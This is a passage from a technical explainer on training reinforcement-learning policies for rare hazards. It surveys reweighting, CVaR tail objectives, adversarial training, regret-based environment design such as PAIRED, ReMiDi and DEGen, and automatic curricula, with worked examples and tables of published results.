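4. The policy learns from this simulated outcome, and not from what happened on the curriculum's own road.

If we applied this to the van, the redraw would put a trolley there 1% of the time, however often the curriculum had placed one, so the car would get no extra practice at that first blind decision. The curriculum helps later in an episode, once the car has seen some evidence. A car that has already skidded twice has good reason to expect more ice, and the curriculum can bring it to that point far more often than ordinary driving would.

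The main experiment used a simulated racing car and patches of black ice that it could not see. On the ice, the car could neither brake nor accelerate. The share of icy track varied from level to level and averaged about 6%. Jiang and colleagues then tested the policies on Formula 1 circuits, which were longer and more complicated than the training tracks. These are the average returns over ten training runs:

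| Ice on the test track | Random levels | Curriculum, uncorrected | Curriculum, naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real mixture (about 6% on average) | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

Under the real mixture, a track with at least 40% ice turns up about once in 2,100 draws. On these tracks, SAMPLR scored about twice as high as training on random levels, and it did no measurably worse in ordinary conditions. At 60% ice and above, no method produced an agent that drove well.

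The uncorrected curriculum did worst in every row because it gave the car less ice than random levels did, not because it made the car too cautious. Ice-free tracks offer higher returns and therefore more regret, so the curriculum favoured them. The experiment shows that a curriculum can distort the frequency of a hazard in either direction and that SAMPLR corrects this, but it is weaker evidence about the overcaution in the van example.

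SAMPLR also had ideal conditions, with access to the exact distribution of ice and a perfect copy of the simulator. An engineer would have to estimate how often a hazard really occurs, which is difficult for the rarest ones. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), a thesis by Jiang that draws on this work, describes biased data as a drawback that comes with a curriculum's benefits.

### Optimising the tail average

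So far the goal has been the best average result, and exaggeration has been a source of error. An engineer who instead wants the policy to give extra weight to bad outcomes can write that explicitly into the objective. The usual choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over a chosen fraction of the worst cases, such as the worst 5% of all cases.

If there is one trolley among 100 vans and the car always drives on, its five worst results are one penalty of 50 and four of 0, so its CVaR at 5% is 10. If it always stops, its five worst results are all penalties of 1, so its CVaR is 1. CVaR at 5% therefore favours stopping, as it does at any fraction below one half. The exaggerated training produced this same policy by accident, whereas here somebody has chosen it deliberately. Its average penalty is still 0.49 higher per van than that of always driving on.

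CVaR also corrects the problem in the opening example, where the careless driver's small gains on ordinary drives outweighed its losses on the rare drives with a hidden child. Over their worst 1% of drives, the careless driver averages about 0.02 points and the careful driver averages 1. But CVaR doesn't make the child appear more often, so the worst 1% of a batch of 400 drives would nearly always be four ordinary drives with slightly low scores.

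The standard training method runs a batch of episodes, ranks them by return, and updates the policy only on the worst fraction. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) applied this to a simulated one-legged robot that had to hop forward without falling. Each round ran the policy once on each of 240 versions of the robot, with different body masses, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia, then trained it on the worst runs. The policy could not observe these properties directly.

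They found that training on only the worst small fraction of runs from the start was unstable. It mostly taught the policy what to avoid before the policy had learned any useful behaviour. They therefore trained on all the runs for the first 100 rounds and only the worst ones for the next 100.

| Training runs used in the second half | Average return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
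| One fixed robot, no variation | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| All | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Worst 20% | 3,097 | 1,833 | 1,527 |
| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Most of the improvement in the average came from plain domain randomisation, which simply varies the robot. Concentrating on the worst 10% then lowered the average by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile. Narrowing to the worst 5% lowered both the average and the 10th percentile and barely improved the 5th percentile. This may be partly because each update then used only 12 runs.

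In another test, Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a policy on robots that all had the same body mass but varied in other properties. The policy still coped with a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass had varied in training. This is mildly encouraging for handling unplanned hazards, but they compared the policy only with one trained on a single fixed robot, so the benefit may come from the variation rather than the focus on bad runs.

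### How training on the worst cases can stall

When training targets the worst 1% of episodes in a batch of 400, it learns from four and discards the other 396. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) showed that discarding episodes this way wastes data and can also stop learning completely.

The main example is a maze with a short route and a long one to the target, which is worth 16 points. Each step deducts one point, up to a maximum of 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard watches the short route and deducts an average of 32 points. The expected deduction is 6.4 points, less than the points lost to the extra steps of the long route. The short route is therefore best on average, but the long route is best for the worst 5% of episodes.

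With standard CVaR training, the agent never learned to take the long route. Early on, it took that route by chance in up to half of its training episodes, but these went well, so none of them fell into the worst 5%. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". Soon, in all of the worst episodes, the agent avoided the guard, wandered about without reaching the target, and scored −32. In the standard formula, an episode's influence on the policy is proportional to R − q, where R is its return and q is the return at the edge of the worst fraction. When all the worst episodes score −32, q is also −32, so R − q is zero for each of them and the policy stops changing.

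Larger batches don't help. Suppose the worst 25% of a policy's episodes have identical returns and training uses only the worst 5% of each batch of 400. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the chance of the policy escaping within a million updates is less than one in ten million, and this bound falls as the batch grows.

A bad result can come from bad luck or from a bad decision, and their remedy treats these differently. A cross-entropy search makes the conditions worse by changing how often the guard appears and how much it charges. The share of episodes used for learning starts at 100% and shrinks to the target over the first 80% of training, and this gradual schedule lets the agent still see what good decisions look like. Importance weights correct for the worsened conditions, and a fifth of the episodes keep the original ones in case the agent's weak points change. Both parts were necessary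 in the maze. With only the gradual schedule, the agent learned the short route, and with only the search, it still did not learn the long one.

They also tested a car that had to follow an erratic leader for 30 seconds. Each of the leader's actions had a 0.2% chance of being an emergency brake. Their method reduced the average cost of the worst 1% of drives by 28% compared with the other methods, and it avoided the rare collisions that ordinary training led to. Standard CVaR training did worse than ordinary training even on the worst 1% of drives, the only ones it is designed to improve.

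The third test used a computer service that had a sudden surge of requests about once every 72 hours. Ordinary training kept four servers running and added more when needed. Standard CVaR training was overcautious and kept eight running permanently. The new method kept five running and added more during a surge. Compared with ordinary training, it cut the cost of the worst 1% of hours by 44% but raised the average cost by 7%.

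All this requires control over the training conditions, some idea of which ones to vary, and computing time to find out which are hard. In *Fast and Robust*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reduce the computing time by training a model to predict which tasks will go badly, so they don't have to run the policy on every candidate.

### Tail-risk training in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods try to learn from the whole batch. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) keep every episode but reduce any return above a cap to the cap. They prove that this gives the same best policy as CVaR if the cap equals that policy's return at the edge of its worst fraction of episodes. For the van and a 5% tail, the cap is −1. Driving on then averages −1.49 and stopping averages −1, so stopping correctly scores higher. The policy still learns from good episodes how to reach the cap, but gains nothing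 by exceeding it.

In a harder version of the guarded maze, all six runs with return capping found the safe route. None of the six standard CVaR runs did, and a version built on the widely used training algorithm PPO succeeded in two of six. Nobody knows the right cap in advance, so Mead and colleagues estimate it during training and set a lower limit for it. In the mazes, setting that limit to the theoretically correct value gave the worst results, because the agent settled on the short route before discovering the long one.

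Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, add quantile learning as a second training signal. CVaR is the average of all the quantiles in the tail, and a program can learn quantiles step by step from every episode, good or bad. In a maze, a moon-landing game and a pole-balancing task, theirs was the only method that combined high returns with consistently safe behaviour. Return capping did not always find the safe route in their maze, but they used the theoretically correct cap, which Mead and colleagues had found to work badly in mazes.

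The CVaR of a whole episode does not break down into separate goals for each step, because the best next move can depend on how the episode has gone so far. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) reformulate the problem so that the policy gets a reward at every step, and prove that their learning method converges. Luo and Delage have not proved that their quantile method converges from an arbitrary starting point.

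These are still small test problems. Luo and Delage left out several standard simulated robots because it was unclear what cautious behaviour would look like for them. Very small fractions also remain hard, because almost no samples fall within them. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) extrapolates from moderately bad outcomes using extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes. This is reasonable when the worst losses are larger versions of common ones, but records of hard braking may contain no information about a different kind of danger, such as a child hidden behind a van.

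Researchers have also applied tail objectives to language models. *TAP* (2026), which trains agents for real-world tasks, uses a softer alternative to CVaR that weights each attempt in proportion to e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is negative. With β = −2, an attempt that scores 0 gets 88% of the weight and one that scores 1 gets 12%, so both still contribute to training. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) reports that tail-trained models improved on the worst quarter of cases, with the largest gains where safety and user-preference labels disagreed.

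A training objective can emphasize the worst responses to each prompt without emphasizing rare prompts. The objective in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) averages the worst responses to each prompt and then takes an ordinary average over prompts, so a dangerous prompt that almost never occurs still has almost no influence. Rare responses are also hard to sample. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) trains a separate sampler to produce bad outputs more often, because the model's own samples contain too few to learn from.

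### When to reweight and when to optimise the tail

If the policy can see a hazard in time to respond, engineers can make that hazard common in training without correcting for it. If the hazard is hidden, and they trust both their estimate of its real frequency and the penalties they have assigned, they should restore the real odds with importance weights or SAMPLR's redraws. In principle, this does not reduce average performance.

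Extreme weights make training noisy, so engineers often limit them, which can bring the distortion back. Greenberg and colleagues keep their weights between 0.2 and 5. In the van example, that limit would raise the weight of a trolley from 0.02 to 0.2, and the policy would go back to stopping every time. This matters less to Greenberg and colleagues because they want a cautious policy anyway.

Optimising the tail average makes sense when small everyday savings cannot make up for a rare disaster, or when the real frequency is uncertain. Optimising the average of the worst 20% of outcomes is mathematically equivalent to preparing for any outcome to be up to five times as likely as assumed. If the trolley might be there 5% of the time, stopping is no longer excessive. Good average results do not guarantee a good tail. In tests of seven training methods, *BCPPO* (2026) found that 18 of 175 finished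 policies stayed within their cost limit on average but exceeded it in the tail. Its own method beat rivals outright in 13 of 30 comparisons. In the other 17, one method had the better return and the other had the better tail.

Average performance worsens by 5% for the hopping robot, 7% for the servers, and 98% for the car at the van. The server policy can detect a growing queue and add machines when a surge arrives, so it needs only one spare. The car gets no warning, so it can avoid the trolley only by stopping at every van.

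## Adversaries that design the training environment

Rajeswaran and colleagues had to choose in advance which of their hopping robot's properties to vary, and the severity of the worst runs depended on chance. A second learner can do some of this selection instead. It controls part of the environment and earns reward when the first learner fails, so it gets better during training at finding conditions that cause failure.

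### An adversary that pushes

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues applied this idea to simulated robots. They reasoned that an error in a simulator acts on a robot much like an extra force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the robot moves as if something were pushing against its feet. A policy that withstands the most damaging pushes should therefore cope with many simulator errors, including ones nobody anticipated.

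Their method, usually shortened to RARL, trains two policies. The protagonist μ controls the robot, and the adversary ν applies forces to it. At each time step t, both observe the state sₜ and choose their actions, aₜ and bₜ. The objective is

max over μ, min over ν, of E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ)]

where r is the protagonist's reward and E is the average over runs. The adversary receives −r, so whatever one side gains the other loses. An exact solution would take far too much computation, so Pinto and colleagues alternated. They froze the adversary and trained the protagonist for a while, then froze the protagonist and trained the adversary, and repeated this until training settled. The adversary has to keep learning, because the protagonist could simply memorise the habits of a fixed one.

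The researchers let the adversary push only certain points: the middle of a balanced pole, the foot of a one-legged hopper, or the torso and both feet of a running "half-cheetah". The adversary learned some clever pushes. For example, when a cart was moving fast under an upright pole, it pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to stay underneath. A backward push would have been easier to counter because the cart could have slowed down.

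Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with the adversary and 50 without. On the four harder tasks, the adversary raised the average return even when nothing disturbed the robot at test time. The difference between the best policies from each group was smaller. The half-cheetah's best return rose from 5,093 to 5,444 and a two-legged walker's from 5,418 to 5,854, while the hopper and a swimming robot did very slightly worse. Much of the benefit came from having fewer bad training runs. The policies trained with the adversary also held up better when the researchers changed the robot's mass and the floor's friction, which had stayed constant in training. This is some evidence that adversarial training prepares policies for unplanned events, though the effect of a heavier body is fairly similar to that of a push.

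The limit on the adversary's force plays a similar role to the fraction in CVaR, because a stronger adversary makes the protagonist train on worse runs. An adversary with too much force can always prevent the robot from doing its task. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can also learn faster than the protagonist, which makes its disturbances too aggressive and the training unstable. Some later methods use stability conditions from control theory, but they need extra tuning. Another method penalises the adversary for large disturbances.

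### One adversary or several

A policy can also overfit to the adversary it trains against. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, give the example of a robot walking east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall over when the wind stops or changes direction. They tested this by pairing policies with adversaries from other training runs. Policies trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against those from other runs. Policies trained against three, with one chosen at random each episode, generally avoided this failure.

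They then tested the policies on robots with altered friction in different parts of the body. The last column is for domain randomisation, which varied mass and friction during training. These are the average returns over ten training runs:

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
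| Four-legged "ant" | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Domain randomisation did best on two of the three robots, but its designers had to know that friction was worth varying. Unlike adversarial training, it also required them to choose a friction range. It did badly on the half-cheetah because the policy specialised in low-friction floors, and it recovered when Vinitsky and colleagues changed the range.

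In separate tests that varied the hopper's mass and overall friction, training with a single adversary gave slightly worse results than training with none, which conflicts with Pinto and colleagues' results. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the results differ because Pinto's team hand-picked the adversary's points of attack. The adversary in Vinitsky's tests could only add to the robot's motor commands.

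A stricter test is to freeze the trained policy and train a new adversary against it. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) did this with simulated cars, letting the new adversary disturb steering and acceleration. Policies trained with robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) earned about as much reward as policies with no adversarial training. A version in which the adversary's reward was not the exact opposite of the car's failed less often. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) used the same kind of test on policies trained against groups of adversaries, and found that focusing on the few that hurt the policy most worked better than averaging over all of them.

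### Why the worst level is often useless

A push has a natural limit on its strength, but an adversary that designs whole levels can make them impossible. The simplest such adversary, the minimax adversary, proposes whichever level gives the current policy the lowest return. *COvolve* (2026), in which language models write both the environments and the policies, expresses this as

Λ(π) = argmin over θ of U_θ(π)

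where θ is a level, π is the policy and U_θ(π) is the policy's expected return on that level. Suppose the adversary can choose among three street scenes:

| Level | Best achievable return | Learner's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: an empty road | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hard but solvable: a hidden child, with the car starting 50 metres back | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Impossible: a child three metres ahead of a car doing 17 mph | 0 | 0 | 0 |

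The minimax adversary keeps picking the impossible level because the learner can never raise its return there. An adversary that maximises regret picks the hidden child. If practice then raises the learner's return on that level from 0.2 to 0.75, the regret falls to 0.05 and the empty road becomes the level with the highest regret. The adversary therefore adjusts its choice of level to the learner's weaknesses without a hand-written schedule.

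Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) observed the first problem with a simulated hopper robot in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. Once a minimax adversary could push the robot's joints as hard as its own motors could, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

They also connected the ways of choosing levels to older rules for making decisions when the probabilities are unknown. Domain randomisation treats every case as equally likely, a rule they credit to Laplace. The minimax adversary follows the statistician Abraham Wald's rule of making the worst outcome as good as possible. Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret, which makes the largest regret as small as possible.

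In one of their examples, Savage's rule and Laplace's rule choose different policies. There are five levels, and a score of 75 or more counts as a success. One policy scores 75 on every level. Five specialist policies each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, which is different for each specialist. The specialists have the higher average, 80, so Laplace's rule picks one of them, even though it always fails on one level. Savage's rule picks the steady policy because its regret is never more than 25, while each specialist has a regret of 100 on the level it fails. The steady policy is probably the right choice for an engineer who worries about rare disasters.

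### PAIRED: estimating regret with a second player

To calculate regret, we need the best achievable return on a level, and for a difficult new level nobody knows it. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second player. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks. The protagonist is the policy that the engineer wants. The antagonist plays the same levels, and the generator builds them. In the main experiments, the levels were mazes on a 13-by-13 grid and the players could see only the 5-by-5 patch in front of them. A round of training goes as follows:

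1. The generator places the player, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks of wall.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The generator and the antagonist receive this regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

In an impossible maze, both players score 0, so the generator gets no reward. It gets the most reward from mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot, especially the easier ones, because faster solutions score higher. The score for solving a maze is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken/steps allowed). If the limit is 250 steps, the antagonist scores 0.91 for solving a maze in 25 steps and 0.55 for solving one in 125. As the protagonist masters short mazes, the generator has to build longer ones.

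The regret estimate is rough. Suppose both players solve a maze in half of their attempts and score 0.9 when they do. The antagonist's best return is then 0.9 and the protagonist's average is 0.45, so the estimated regret is 0.45 even though the players are equally good. The estimate is partly right, since a policy that solved the maze reliably would score 0.45 more than the protagonist's average. But it makes the players' reward noisy, because each player's reward depends on the other's luck. Dennis and colleagues found that the players learned to solve more complex mazes when they trained on the ordinary maze reward and only the generator used regret.

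### What the theorems guarantee

Two results support the method. The first is that any minimax regret policy, meaning one that minimises the largest regret, succeeds on every solvable level if three conditions hold. Every outcome must be clearly a success or a failure, the gap between the worst success and the best failure must be wider than the range of returns within either group, and some single policy must succeed on every solvable level. The gap matters because it makes the regret from failing on a solvable level larger than the regret from even the clumsiest success.

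The maze reward does not meet this condition. Successes earn from about 0.1 when very slow to nearly 1 when very fast, a range of about 0.9, but the slowest earn only about 0.1 more than a failure. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the experiments that made PAIRED known, although it would if the designers reduced the bonus for speed.

The second result assumes that PAIRED's training game has reached a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. It also assumes that the generator and the antagonist have jointly found their best reply to the protagonist. Under those assumptions, the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret. Without the second assumption, equilibrium guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly. Training is not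 guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

### The maze experiments

Dennis and colleagues tested the trained policies on mazes designed by people. All the methods coped with simple layouts. On a spiral-like "Labyrinth", PAIRED's policies succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for minimax training and none for domain randomisation. On a harder maze, PAIRED's policies succeeded in 18% of attempts and the other two methods never succeeded. Each figure comes from only 50 attempts, ten for each of five training runs. The researchers had also tuned the methods on a different labyrinth and a different maze, so the test layouts were new but of a type already used in tuning.

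The way the generator places objects greatly affected what the protagonist learned. In one version, the generator went through all 169 squares in order and decided what to put in each. The longest routes that the protagonist learned to solve in that version averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the version that Dennis and colleagues adopted. They suspect that an untrained generator of the first type produces mostly impossible mazes. Neither player can learn from those, so unless the generator sometimes produces a solvable maze, regret stays at zero and gives it no signal about what to change.

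### Why the generator is hard to train

In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) investigated why PAIRED does worse in practice than its theory suggests. The generator makes dozens of decisions before it receives a single number as feedback, and that number also depends on two agents that are still changing. They found two common ways for training to go wrong.

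The first problem is that the generator settles too early on a narrow set of designs. In one maze experiment, it built increasingly empty mazes, which taught the protagonist little. The second problem appeared in a car-racing game, where the early tracks were too hard for the protagonist and it never recovered. After five million steps it still could not drive a simple round track, while the antagonist, trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks, drove it easily. The generator could therefore keep earning regret indefinitely from trivial tracks that taught the protagonist nothing.

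Mediratta and colleagues tried a remedy for each problem. An entropy bonus rewards the networks for keeping their choices varied, and a copying term trains the protagonist to imitate the antagonist. They compared these with Robust PLR, a method that replays the best of a supply of random levels. In mazes with a budget of 25 blocks, the average success rates on 12 test mazes were:

| Training method | Success rate |
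|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| With copying only | 18% |
| With entropy bonus only | 45% |
| With both | 59% |
| Robust PLR | 64% |

Copying helped only once the levels were varied. The best combination of techniques also changed from task to task. The racing game worked best when both players copied each other, and that version clearly beat Robust PLR on real Formula 1 circuits. In mazes with up to 60 blocks, the entropy bonus worked best without copying. An engineer with a new task would have to find the right combination by trial.

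### When the largest regret cannot shrink

Even a perfect generator with an exact measure of regret can stop a policy from learning. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) calls this regret stagnation. Its example uses two T-shaped mazes that look the same to the player, with the goal on the left in one and on the right in the other. Reaching the goal earns 1 and going the wrong way loses 1. The player can only guess, which earns 0 on average, so the regret is 1.0 on each maze. The generator can also offer ordinary mazes, where success earns 0.9 and failure earns 0, so the regret is at most 0.9. It therefore always chooses the T-mazes. A policy that guesses at the T-mazes satisfies minimax regret whether it solves every ordinary maze or fails them all.

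The car at the parked van has the same difficulty when it cannot see whether a trolley is there. With the earlier penalties of 1 for a needless stop and 50 for a collision, a car that stops with probability q has a regret of q when there is no trolley and 50 × (1 − q) when there is one. The larger of the two is smallest when q is 50/51, where both are 0.98. More practice cannot reduce this worst-case regret, so the generator would keep producing vans as long as the car's regret on everything else was below 0.98. The resulting policy stops at 98% of vans, even if only 1% of real ones hide a trolley, because minimax regret does not depend on how often each level occurs.

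Beukman and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called ReMiDi, which works in stages:

1. Train a generator and a policy on the highest-regret levels until progress stops.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour in every situation that could arise on those levels.
3. Start a new generator that can choose only levels the policy can tell apart from the earlier ones, and train the policy only in the new situations.
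4. Repeat until every level has had its turn or, in practice, for about four stages.

They prove that if each stage reaches equilibrium, regret on earlier levels stays the same and the worst regret on the remaining levels never rises.

The clearest test of ReMiDi is a game with 64 levers, of which one is correct. The right lever earns 1 and any other loses 1. On some levels the player can see which lever is correct. On the rest this is hidden, so the player has to guess, and the stakes are ten times as high. Random guessing leaves a regret of about 19.7 on the hidden levels but only about 2 on the visible ones. A standard regret-based method trained almost entirely on the hidden levels, and its policy kept guessing even when it could see the correct lever. ReMiDi's policy did equally well on the hidden levels and was always right on the visible ones. In a similar test on four simulated robots,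 the standard method's returns ranged from −50 to 126 and ReMiDi's from 193 to 344.

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to have the fault, and acknowledge that it has rarely been a problem in the usual benchmarks. One reason is that real methods use inaccurate estimates of regret, which accidentally keep some variety in the levels. The fault may therefore become more serious as the estimates improve. ReMiDi also has to know which situations each level can produce, which is easy to work out for levers but much harder for city streets.

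### Building the level while the learner explores it

PAIRED also works poorly when a level requires a skill that neither player has. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, added a key and a locked door to the mazes. In most random mazes the player can walk around the door, and only a few require the key. Since the antagonist trains on the same mazes as the protagonist, it doesn't learn to use the key either. Both fail, so the estimated regret is zero and the generator isn't rewarded for building more such mazes. PAIRED's policies did extremely badly on test mazes that needed the key. This matters for rare events because PAIRED can't distinguish a level that is solvable but beyond both players from an impossible one.

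Mead and colleagues changed both the generator and the regret estimate. Their generator, DEGen, fills in each square of the maze only when it comes into the learner's view. This lets the program credit each part of the maze with the regret that arises soon afterwards. A conventional generator receives one score for the whole maze, including parts the learner never visited.

The new estimate, maximised negative advantage, needs no antagonist. It uses a network that predicts the learner's final return from its current position. For a stretch of n steps with no reward along the way, and leaving out the small discount for delay, the estimate is

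G = max(V₀, V₁, …, Vₙ) − Vₙ

where Vₖ is the predicted return after k steps. Suppose the prediction is 0.5 at the start, rises to 0.8 as the learner nears the goal, and drops to 0.1 when it meets a locked door without the key. Then G is 0.7. If the predictions are accurate and the maze has no element of chance, a return of at least 0.8 must have been possible, so the learner has lost at least 0.7. The full method averages G over stretches of different lengths and over every moment of the attempt.

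An impossible maze might score well if a prediction is too high. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any maze the learner has never solved. This rule excludes impossible mazes, but also solvable ones that the learner has not yet solved. In the three-level table, the hidden child could score above zero only if the learner's 0.2 included at least one success.

They compared DEGen with two methods that depend on random levels: PLR, which replays them, and ACCEL, which also edits them. All three used the new estimate. The table gives average success rates on eight hand-designed key mazes, over eight training runs:

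| Size of training maze | DEGen | PLR | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 × 13 | 93% | 84% | 90% |
| 17 × 17 | 78% | 77% | 57% |
| 21 × 21 | 80% | 43% | 31% |

DEGen had a large advantage only in the biggest mazes, where random placement rarely produces a maze that requires the key. In the smallest mazes, the estimate mattered more than the generator. PLR's success rate was 84% with the new estimate, but 29% and 3% with two older ones. A generator that built the whole maze in advance reached 8%, even with the new estimate.

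But the new estimate made ACCEL worse at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. ACCEL solved 51% of the test levels with an older estimate and 21% with the new one, while DEGen solved 49%. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, and Mead and colleagues suggest that many of the rest are already hard, so a score that favours difficult levels helps less. Four of the 20 test levels were not solved by any method.

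DEGen also needed about 26 hours per run on one graphics processor, compared with six or seven for the other two methods. The comparisons gave every method the same number of training updates, not the same computing time, so part of DEGen's lead in the large mazes may reflect the extra computation. DEGen also needs to know exactly which parts of a level the learner can see at each moment. In a grid maze this only requires counting squares, but Mead and colleagues expect it to be much harder in 3D games and on real robots. They suggest that a learned model of the world could generate the learner's observations directly.

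## Choosing the next level: ranges, replay, editing and learnability

PAIRED needs a second player and careful tuning, and DEGen took about four times as much computing time as replaying random levels. Many curricula avoid these problems by not training a generator. They vary a list of settings or draw levels at random, and choose what the policy practises next by applying a fixed rule to its results.

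### Widening the ranges

In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Existing software computed which faces to turn, and a policy trained entirely in simulation had to turn them with five fingers without dropping the cube. With ordinary domain randomisation, engineers choose a range for every physical property, such as the friction of the fingers, then try the policy on the real hand and adjust the ranges. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) introduced automatic domain randomisation, which sets and adjusts these ranges automatically.

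Every property starts at a single value, based on measurements of the real hand. The program then repeats this cycle:

1. Pick one property at random, and flip a coin to choose the upper or lower end of its current range.
2. Fix the property at that end, draw all the others from their ranges, run the policy, and record how many goals it reaches.
3. Once that end has enough results, average them. If the average is above an upper threshold, move the end outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move the end inwards.
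4. Clear the results for that end and continue.

Between these tests, the policy trains on levels drawn from the full ranges. In OpenAI's example, training begins with one cube size, and the range of sizes grows as the policy improves.

Akkaya and colleagues measured the effect on an easier task, in which the hand had to turn a plain block to one orientation after another. The best possible score was 50 orientations in a row.

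| Training ranges | Training time | Average in simulation | Average on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by engineers | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, largest run | longer, with more computers | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The simulated test used the engineers' ranges, which favored the policy trained on them. After equal training time, that policy scored two points higher than the automatic method's in simulation but did much worse on the real hand. By then, the automatic ranges were on average at least 1.6 times as wide as the engineers'. A real hand differs from its simulation in ways nobody has listed, so the real-hand result is encouraging evidence that wide variation helps with unplanned conditions. But each row describes one policy and only ten trials on the real hand,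 and the best policy also had far more computing power. The automatic method barely helped the network that located the block in camera images, whose average orientation error on real pictures fell from 5.19 to 5.09 degrees.

Widening the ranges gradually also sped up learning. Policies that Akkaya and colleagues trained from scratch on fixed ranges all learned more slowly than the policy whose ranges grew, and those with the widest ranges learned most slowly. The policy's network has a memory, and the researchers suspect that very wide ranges force it to work out the properties of the hand and object during the episode, because it cannot memorise a solution for each combination. According to OpenAI figures quoted by Packt Hub, the success rate on the cube was 60%, or 20% for the hardest scrambles. Training took about 13,000 years of simulated practice.

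For rare events, the method is weakest when failure depends on a combination of properties. Each test puts only one property at its limit, and training draws each property evenly from its range. If a failure requires three particular properties to be in the top tenth of their ranges, only one training run in 1,000 will contain that combination. Average performance will hardly change, so the ranges can keep widening even if the policy fails every time the combination occurs.

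### Promoting and demoting robots

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a simpler rule to train four-legged robots on rough ground. The simulated ground consisted of square tiles, eight metres across. Slopes ranged from flat to 25 degrees, and stairs and obstacles from 5 to 20 centimetres high. Each robot started in the middle of a tile with an instruction to walk in a certain direction at a certain speed. Its result determined its next tile:

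- If it walked off the tile, it moved up a level.
- If it covered less than half the distance that its target speed required, it moved down a level.
- If it did neither, it stayed at the same level.
- If it completed the top level, it went back to a randomly chosen one.

An episode lasted up to 20 seconds, so a robot with a target speed of 0.3 metres per second had to cover six metres. It moved down a level if it covered less than three metres, and up a level if it passed the edge, at least four metres from its starting point. Returning robots to a random level keeps the policy from forgetting gentle slopes while it trains on the steepest ones. The robots also end up evenly spread over all the levels, which is a sign that training can stop.

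With 4,096 robots on one graphics processor, training took less than 20 minutes. The final policy almost always climbed 20-centimetre stairs, the highest used in training. It could not climb slopes steeper than 25 degrees, the training limit, though it sometimes slid down them safely. Some of those failures may have been unavoidable, because a foot begins to slip at about 27 degrees at the lowest friction used in training.

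The terrain rule requires the designer to order the levels by difficulty. That is easy for stairs, but a street with a van, a queue of cars and a child has no obvious place in such an order. Automatic domain randomisation doesn't need the order, but it can vary only the properties that someone has listed.

### Replaying levels that still have something to teach

*Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) introduced a method, PLR, that can work with levels in no particular order. It keeps a store of levels that the policy has already tried, each with a score for how much the policy could still learn from it. The training cycle is short:

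1. With a fixed probability, such as one half, generate a random level. Otherwise, replay one from the store.
2. Run the policy on the level, train on the results, and calculate the level's score.
3. Add a new level if the store has room. If the store is full, find the level with the lowest chance of replay and replace it if the new level has a higher score.

The chance of replaying level i depends on its score and on how long ago the policy last played it. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) gives the formula as

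P(i) = (1 − ρ) × Sᵢ + ρ × Tᵢ

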